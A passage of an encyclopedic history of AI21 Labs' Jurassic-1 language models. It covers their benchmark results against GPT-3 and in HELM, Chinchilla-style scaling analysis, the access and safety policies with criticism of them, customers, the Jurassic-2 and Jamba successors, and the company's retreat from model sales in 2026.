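J1-Jumbo did worse than Davinci on the test of gender bias within a sentence. It preferred the stereotype in 75.4% of cases, against 73.3% for Davinci, and its combined score was 45.7, against 50.1. J1-Jumbo preferred the gender stereotype less often than Davinci when choosing a following sentence, at 59.5% against 63.2%. Lieber and colleagues call their models "marginally less biased" overall but warn against drawing strong conclusions from one benchmark. They also observed that Jurassic-1 tended to refer to a doctor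 as "he" and a nurse as "she".

### Trivia and dialogue in 2021

In September 2021, Abhishek Iyer, an outside tester, gave J1-Jumbo 157 trivia questions in the style of a quiz show and reported the results in VentureBeat. J1-Jumbo answered 55.4% correctly, slightly above the human average of 52%, but GPT-3 had answered 73%.

The gap between the models was widest on easy questions. Of the 58 questions that at least 90% of the human players got right, GPT-3 missed 4 and J1-Jumbo missed 12. One question asked which word the Q in "Q-tips" stands for, with the hint that it relates to high standards. GPT-3 answered "Quality" and J1-Jumbo answered "Quarts". On the 20 hardest questions, the models were almost equal, with 13 and 14 errors, and they gave the same wrong answer to nine questions.

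The test conditions favored GPT-3. Its score came from a few-shot prompt that OpenAI had supplied and probably tuned for its own models, while J1-Jumbo's came from a zero-shot prompt. Iyer also tried GPT-3's question-and-answer prompts on J1-Jumbo, but J1-Jumbo did best without examples. Adding an empty line at the start of the prompt, or an extra space at the end of each line, changed J1-Jumbo's output.

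In OpenAI's own tests on TriviaQA, adding examples to the prompt raised GPT-3's accuracy by about 7 points. As a rough estimate, a similar effect here would explain less than half of the 18-point gap, so GPT-3 probably did recall more facts of this kind. A prompt tuned for J1-Jumbo might have narrowed the gap further.

J1-Jumbo did better in a study of dialogue, but against a much weaker model. *Jurassic is (almost) All You Need* (Reed, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested models for Athena, a conversational system built at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Each model received facts in a fixed format, such as "Wonder Woman, director, Patty Jenkins", and had to turn them into a natural remark. The study compared J1-Jumbo with a 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo, a free model, which was less than a hundredth of J1-Jumbo's size.

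Three experts judged how coherent the outputs were, on a scale where 3 was a good score, and what share of the given facts each output expressed.

| Test | Coherence, GPT-Neo | Coherence, J1-Jumbo | Facts expressed, GPT-Neo | Facts expressed, J1-Jumbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies, music, TV and sports, 10 examples | 2.83 | 2.96 | 77% | 89% |
| Unfamiliar kinds of fact, 2 examples | 2.58 | 2.80 | 41% | 72% |
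| Video games, 10 examples for each type of remark | 2.50 | 2.85 | 83% | 73% |

J1-Jumbo's advantage was largest when it had only two examples and they did not cover the kinds of facts it was given. It added false information in 4% of those outputs, compared with 12% for GPT-Neo. On video games it wrote more naturally but left out more of the facts, and it was less reliable at producing the requested type of remark, such as a suggestion or an opinion. Reed and colleagues concluded that J1-Jumbo was good enough for live use. They did not test GPT-3, so the study does not show which of the two large models was better.

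### Stanford's HELM

Stanford's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) was the broadest independent comparison. It tested 30 models from 12 organizations on 16 core tasks, including question answering, summarization and the detection of toxic comments. Every model received the same prompts, normally with five examples, and the researchers repeated each test with three different sets of examples.

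They ranked 28 of the models by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons each model won against other models across the tasks. To measure robustness, they altered the inputs, for instance by adding typos, and counted each model's worst result across the versions.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy rank | Robustness rank | Toxicity rank (1 = least toxic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | Not published | 1 | 1 | 11 |
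| J1-Jumbo | 178 billion | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| davinci (original GPT-3) | 175 billion | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| J1-Grande | 17 billion | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| J1-Large | 7.5 billion | 14 | 13 | 26 |
| text-curie-001 | Not published | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| curie | 6.7 billion | 17 | 17 | 15 |

J1-Jumbo ranked one place above the original GPT-3 (davinci) in accuracy and robustness, and one place below it in fairness. Differences this small mean little, particularly because davinci's results varied unusually widely with the choice of examples. On one question-answering task, davinci scored 0.376 with one set of examples and 0.636 with another. The HELM paper's text ranks J1-Jumbo tenth in accuracy, but its chart shows it in sixth place.

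The models whose names begin with "text-" are OpenAI's instruction-trained versions of GPT-3, meaning they were trained further to do what a user asks. The strongest, text-davinci-002, won more than 90% of its accuracy comparisons. It solved 35.0% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Only an OpenAI model trained for computer code did better, and no other model passed 16%. Anthropic's instruction-trained model came third in overall accuracy with only 52 billion parameters. By late 2022, J1-Jumbo had matched the GPT-3 of 2020 but was well behind the models OpenAI was selling. The smaller instruction-trained models did less well, and J1-Large ranked above both versions of Curie.

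J1-Grande came fairly close to J1-Jumbo with less than a tenth of the parameters. It ranked five places below J1-Jumbo and was the most accurate model in the ranking with fewer than 50 billion parameters. On BoolQ, for example, HELM reported scores of 68.3% for J1-Large, 72.2% for J1-Grande and 77.6% for J1-Jumbo. J1-Jumbo's advantage over J1-Grande almost disappeared when HELM altered the questions, with scores of 65.0% and 64.3%. A later beta version of J1-Grande reached 81.2% on the unaltered questions, more than J1-Jumbo.

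J1-Jumbo ranked second on toxicity and J1-Large 26th, but the differences were tiny. Liang and colleagues found that nearly all models produced toxic text at rates close to zero on the core tasks. J1-Jumbo also ranked as the least biased of the 28 models in gender representation, while davinci was among the four most biased. The gender measure is based on how evenly a model's writing mentions men and women. StereoSet tests which sentences a model assigns a higher probability, so J1-Jumbo could do well on one and badly on the other.

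Liang and colleagues could not report results on two search tasks for any of the three Jurassic-1 models because AI21's API returned incorrect probabilities. A tokenizer error also prevented them from reporting J1-Jumbo's and J1-Grande's results on the closed-book version of NaturalQuestions, in which a model answers factual questions without a reference text. That was the core task most similar to Iyer's trivia test, so HELM's results did not settle whether J1-Jumbo was worse than GPT-3 at recalling facts.

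HELM's results also cast doubt on AI21's emphasis on text prediction. Across all models, Liang and colleagues found that prediction scores on the Pile, the collection from which AI21 had taken most of its test documents, were a poor guide to accuracy. The five models that best predicted the Pile all had openly available parameters. One of them, GPT-J, has 6 billion parameters and had been trained on the Pile, but it ranked 18th in accuracy on the core tasks, twelve places below J1-Jumbo.

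The testing method can change a score by more than the difference between two models. OPT, a 175-billion-parameter model from Meta, scored 79.1% on HellaSwag when it rated each answer separately, the method OpenAI had used with GPT-3. It scored 30.2%, barely above guessing, when it was given all the answers in one prompt, with five examples, and asked for a letter. AI21's scores and HELM's are therefore not directly comparable, even on tasks with the same name.

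### Too little text for its size

J1-Jumbo was trained on 300 billion tokens, only 1.7 per parameter. In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that this was far too few. They trained more than 400 models, varying the model size and the amount of text, and found that developers should increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion. With ten times the computing power, a laboratory should make the model about 3.2 times as large and train it on 3.2 times as much text, whereas the earlier scaling laws had recommended a model 5.4 times as large. Their results imply a ratio of roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

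By that rule, a model of J1-Jumbo's size needs about 3.6 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as it had. AI21 could also have built a smaller model for the same cost. The computation needed for training is approximately

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For J1-Jumbo this gives 3.2 × 10²³ operations. Setting D to 20N, the same computation would have trained a model with about 52 billion parameters on one trillion tokens.

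Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The first term is the loss no model can avoid, the second comes from having too few parameters, and the third from having too little text. For J1-Jumbo the second term is about 0.06 and the third about 0.25, so the shortage of text added about four times as much loss as the limit on size. The smaller model would have had a total loss of about 1.96, compared with 2.00 for J1-Jumbo. These figures are approximate for Jurassic-1 because DeepMind used different text and a different tokenizer. Counted in GPT-3's shorter tokens, J1-Jumbo's training text came to about 2.3 tokens per parameter, still far below 20.

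DeepMind tested its rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computation as training its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that Chinchilla also outperformed GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Megatron-Turing NLG on a wide range of tasks.

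GPT-3 had the same 1.7 tokens per parameter, so the shortage did not disadvantage J1-Jumbo against it, but it did allow smaller models to compete with both. In HELM's accuracy ranking, two models with about 52 billion parameters, from Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere, placed above J1-Jumbo. DeepMind's rule gives almost exactly that size for J1-Jumbo's computing budget, though Anthropic's model also benefited from instruction training.

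## Access, customers and competition, 2021 to 2026

In August 2021, anyone with a phone number could sign up and use J1-Jumbo the same day, but large-scale use needed AI21's approval. The company retired Jurassic-1 less than two years later, and in 2026 it stopped selling standalone language models.

### The open beta

Developers first opened an account on AI21 Studio, a website with an API. AI21 verified a phone number for each account. A commenter in *New GPT-3 competitor* objected that the company's privacy policy did not list phone numbers among the data it collected.

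The free allowance was 10,000 tokens a day on J1-Jumbo and 30,000 on J1-Large. In English, 10,000 Jurassic-1 tokens typically cover about 61,000 bytes, or roughly 10,000 words. Abhishek Iyer wrote in VentureBeat that the allowance was enough for experiments on the website but too little for benchmarks through the API. AI21 raised Iyer's limit on request.

Developers who wanted to serve many users had to apply for a custom model, a copy of Jurassic-1 trained further on their own examples. AI21 Labs said 50 to 100 examples could be enough, whereas developers before GPT-3 had usually needed thousands. Yoav Shoham told VentureBeat that custom models were less likely than usual to lose general abilities while learning a new task. He attributed this to "a bit of a secret sauce," which he did not explain. Each customer had exclusive use of its custom model, but AI21 ran it on its own service and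 kept the parameters private.

AI21 reviewed every custom-model application by hand. Approved customers could exceed the beta's cap. They paid according to use, or by subscription if they were large companies.

In its press release, AI21 Labs contrasted this policy with OpenAI's and called it "open to everyone". That was true for experiments, since AI21, unlike OpenAI, required no check at the start of a project. The rules for live applications were much closer, since both companies reviewed each application before launch.

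### Safety limits and criticism

AI21 presented the cap on generated text as its main protection against misuse during the beta. The cap made J1-Jumbo a poor tool for mass spam, because 10,000 words is only about 200 comments of 50 words each, and the phone check made it harder to collect accounts. But the cap limited only the quantity of text, so a customer's chatbot could stay far below it and still insult someone.

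VentureBeat reported that AI21 used no toxicity filter and had not trained the model further on examples of acceptable answers, which OpenAI had done in a project called PALMS. EleutherAI, a group that builds free language models, had at least tried to exclude the most biased sources from its training data. AI21 also refused to say whether it would let outsiders audit the models or study their outputs before launch.

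Os Keyes, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, was among the outsiders who got early access, if not the only one. Using AI21's preset scenarios, Keyes got the model to generate text implying that people who love Jews are closed-minded and people who hate them are "extremely open-minded". The model also defined an antisemitic slur as meaning any Jew. Keyes found no leaks of private data but called the model "fragile" and argued that AI21 was selling it as far more general than it was. If some of AI21's own showcase examples failed so easily, customers had little reason to rely on the model for untested tasks.

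Keyes's examples show that such failures were easy to produce, but they don't show how often the failures would occur in ordinary use. Stanford's HELM tests later found almost no toxic text from J1-Jumbo on standard tasks. The two findings are compatible, because few standard tasks prompt a model to generalize about Jews.

AI21 answered the questions about bias with its StereoSet results, but it could not use them to answer Keyes's objection because the test uses only prepared sentences. Shoham said that AI21 took misuse "extremely seriously" and had taken measures against "the potential harms that have plagued others". He also said that language models needed "semantic elements" as well as more data and computing power, but this was a plan for later models.

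VentureBeat noted that AI21 had not committed to recommendations from researchers at OpenAI and Stanford, which included filtering a model's output and testing the model for bias before release. AI21 moved closer to them in June 2022, when it published joint principles for deploying language models with OpenAI and Cohere. The three companies recommended usage rules and listed rate limits, content filters and application approval as possible ways to enforce them. AI21 had used rate limits and application approval since the launch.

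### Reactions to the launch

Few observers considered Jurassic-1 a scientific advance. Connor Leahy of EleutherAI told VentureBeat that J1-Jumbo contained nothing fundamentally new, but he called it an impressive feat of engineering and had "little doubt" that it would match GPT-3. AI21 had built the model with a small staff, 15 months after OpenAI presented GPT-3. The methods were public, so the main obstacles were money and engineering skill.

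The opening post in *New GPT-3 competitor* pointed out that J1-Jumbo was only slightly larger than GPT-3. Earlier trends had suggested that a successor to GPT-3 would have at least ten times as many parameters. The post raised the possibility that companies no longer considered it economical to build larger models, or to try many different designs at that size. This is plausible for a company with AI21's budget, but Megatron-Turing NLG soon showed that it was not true of the whole industry.

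OpenAI's service had gone more than a year without a real competitor. One commenter, who cared mainly about the public API, expected AI21 to pick up customers whom OpenAI had driven away with "heavy-handed, arbitrary, and last-minute restrictions". Another asked how well Jurassic-1 could replace GPT-3 in existing products. If customers could switch easily, suppliers would have little power to set prices.

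Leahy raised a similar concern when he asked "whether such services can be run profitably with fierce competition". AI21 had to pay to train each model before earning anything from it, and then pay for the computing used by every request. Its main competitor had more money and an almost identical product.

### Customers and the end of OpenAI's waiting list

AI21 lost its advantage in access when OpenAI removed its waiting list in November 2021, giving its progress on safeguards as the reason.

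Ori Goshen later said that AI21 was the first company to offer open access to large language models without a waiting list. This is fair for commercial services with models of GPT-3's size, but developers could already download EleutherAI's much smaller GPT-J. According to the forum commenter, many people whom OpenAI had shut out were using it.

In September 2021, Iyer listed four disadvantages of Jurassic-1: AI21 had not announced any prices, the free allowance was small, and the model lacked both tested prompts and specialized versions like OpenAI's for following instructions and writing code.

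When it launched the next generation of models in March 2023, AI21 Labs (2023) named three Jurassic-1 customers:

- Latitude, the maker of the text adventure AI Dungeon, used the model to produce more game worlds at lower cost.
- Harambee built a chatbot to increase sign-ups for its youth employment programs.
- Verb built a writing tool for authors.

AI21 also claimed "thousands of live applications" but did not say how much any of them used the model. Latitude is the most useful example because its AI Dungeon had previously run on GPT-3, so at least one substantial customer did switch, as the forum commenter had predicted. AI21 mentioned only the savings, not OpenAI's restrictions.

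From November 30, 2022, customers could also use Jurassic-1 through Amazon SageMaker, a cloud service for machine learning, according to AI21 Labs' *Press Room*. This gave AI21, a small company, access to Amazon's many business customers. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same day, which soon made OpenAI's models far better known than AI21's.

### Jurassic-2 and the retirement of Jurassic-1

AI21 Labs launched Jurassic-2 on March 9, 2023. Like Jurassic-1, it came in Large, Grande and Jumbo sizes, and each size had a version trained to follow instructions. It handled six more languages, including Spanish and German. The company advertised responses up to 30% faster for the Jumbo models. It also added five services for specific jobs, such as summarizing articles and correcting grammar.

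The press release's headline called Jurassic-2 "the World's Most Advanced Language Model". *AI21 Labs looking to challenge OpenAI in language model race*, an article in the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, put it second in the world, behind OpenAI's Davinci models, but didn't say which ranking this came from. OpenAI released GPT-4 five days later.

AI21 advertised J1-Jumbo's parameter count in 2021 but did not publish Jurassic-2's at launch. The later figure, which may explain why AI21 stopped advertising size, appeared more than a year after the launch in Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024), part of an index that scores developers on how much they disclose about their models.

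| | J1-Jumbo | Jurassic-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 178 billion | 60 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.2 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.7 | 20 |
| Computation (operations) | 3.2 × 10²³ (estimate) | 6.0 × 10²³ (AI21's figure) |

AI21 gave only one size for Jurassic-2, presumably that of the Jumbo model. That model has a third of J1-Jumbo's parameters and was trained on four times as many tokens. Its 20 training tokens per parameter match DeepMind's rule, so AI21 very probably followed it. DeepMind's formula predicts a loss of about 1.95 for Jurassic-2 and 2.00 for J1-Jumbo, though the comparison is rough because the models differ in languages and training text. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, which mattered because AI21 paid for the computing behind every answer.

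The Stanford report also shows changes in AI21's safety practices. AI21 now used human feedback in training and hired outside evaluators to test the model for bias, toxicity and misinformation with up to 15,000 prompts. It placed no restrictions on outsiders who wanted to study the model's limitations through the API, which partly answered the question about audits that it had refused to answer in 2021. But AI21 had not filtered harmful content out of the training data, and it reported no evaluations from before the release. It also gave Stanford CRFM conflicting answers, saying that it did not augment its data but that outside organizations helped with "the filtering and augmentation phases".

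AI21 retired all Jurassic-1 models on June 1, 2023, according to the schedule Shinan announced in *Transitioning to Jurassic-2*. J1-Jumbo had been available for less than 22 months. Users of the standard models had to do little more than change "j1" to "j2" in the address to which their software sent requests. Customers with custom models had to train new ones. This training was free until June 1, but AI21 began charging for the use of Jurassic-2 on May 1.

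When AI21 retired Jurassic-1, its API customers lost even the models they had trained on their own examples, whereas a developer who had downloaded GPT-J could keep using it indefinitely.

### Jamba and the end of model sales

In 2024 AI21 replaced the Jurassic design with Jamba. Some of Jamba's layers use self-attention, which takes a lot of computation on long texts, but most use a state-space model (SSM), which carries forward a fixed-size summary of the text so far. Microsoft's catalog page *AI21 Labs* lists two later versions, Jamba 1.5 Mini and Large, with 52 and 398 billion parameters. Both are sparse, using only 12 and 94 billion parameters at a time, respectively. They accept 256,000 tokens of context, about 125 times as many as Jurassic-1.

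AI21 also changed its access policy by publishing Jamba's parameters. Customers could then run the model on their own computers, and AI21 could no longer withdraw it from them.

AI21 announced $155 million of new funding in August 2023, and Calcalist puts the full round at $200 million, at a valuation of $1.4 billion. AI21 did not complete another major round after that. In April 2025 it stopped developing Wordtune, its writing assistant, and focused increasingly on Maestro, a system for companies that use AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps). Maestro predicts the cost and chance of success of different combinations of models and tools, then runs simulations to find the best one.

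By early 2026 AI21's owners were looking for a buyer. Advanced talks with Nvidia, at a reported price of $2 billion to $3 billion, ended without a sale. Calcalist's *Nebius in talks to acquire AI21 after Nvidia deal falls through* (2026) estimated AI21's annual revenue at about $50 million, so the price would have been 40 to 60 times revenue. Observers thought Nvidia mainly wanted AI21's researchers. Talks with Nebius, which rents out computing power for AI, also failed.

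On May 18, 2026, AI21 told its staff that it would cut its workforce from about 180 to 70 and stop selling standalone models. According to Calcalist's *AI21 cuts more than 60% of its workforce in major strategic overhaul*, the company said that selling models alone did not bring in sufficiently sustainable revenue. AI21 also halted development of Jamba, which left Maestro as its only active product line.

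AI21 described its deal with Nebius as a commercial partnership in which Nebius would add Maestro to its cloud service. Anonymous sources in Calcalist's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers* said Nebius was really paying for the engineers, many of whom would move to its offices. AI21 denied this. Both versions involve tens of millions of dollars, so they may describe the same payment.

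Calcalist's *Amnon Shashua to leave AI21 after nine years* reported on July 7 that Shashua would leave both the company and its board. He played down the connection with the earlier layoffs. He told Shahaf (2026), in *אמנון שעשוע*, that he had stepped back from AI21 three or four years earlier and had only now made it formal. He had co-founded another AI company, AAI, in late 2023.

### Why the business shrank

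The cost of computing is one explanation. Calcalist argues that competing with the largest AI companies takes huge investments in computers, and AI21 had raised only about $336 million in nine years. Cohere, which also sells language models to businesses, had raised more than $2 billion. But AI21 lacked money partly because its sales were weak. Its revenue reportedly stayed below $50 million for several years, while Cohere reached an annual rate of about $200 million and the French company Mistral about $400 million. Companies outside the top tier could therefore sell models, although the revenue figures don't show whether Cohere or Mistral made a profit.

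Calcalist also blames the number of product lines. AI21 sold a writing assistant, Wordtune, to consumers, language models to developers and specialized systems to large companies, and each needed its own marketing and support. The company kept an expensive organization ready for growth that never came. This explanation fits the order in which AI21 later closed its products, though Wordtune had given it a business before Jurassic-1 existed.

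AI21 attributed some of its difficulties in raising money to the war in Israel. The war disrupted its work. When a reporter visited Shoham for Calcalist's *Both the utopia and apocalypse scenarios ignore AI's limitations* (2026), missiles were flying toward Tel Aviv, the offices were almost empty, and an earlier missile had hit the building next door. But the war did not stop investment in other Israeli AI companies. AAI raised hundreds of millions of dollars, and Nebius bought the Israeli startup Tavily for up to $400 million in early 2026.

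Another explanation is AI21's strategy. The company said it built specialized systems for industries that need reliable answers, instead of one model for every purpose. Critics told Calcalist that this reflected Shashua's habit of trying to educate the market rather than adapt to it. People close to the company said its leaders had understood by 2024 that language models had limits and that the future lay in agents. If so, AI21 kept developing and selling standalone models for about two years after its leaders began to doubt the future of such models.

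The remaining founders, Shoham and Goshen, told the newspaper Globes in November 2026 that they had gone through "five stages of grief in an hour", a phrase used as the article's title, *עברנו חמישה שלבי אבל בשעה* (Gilead, 2026). They acknowledged mistakes and called the parting from Shashua healthy. Gilead counts four changes of business focus since the company's founding and reports that Nvidia has embraced the company's new product.
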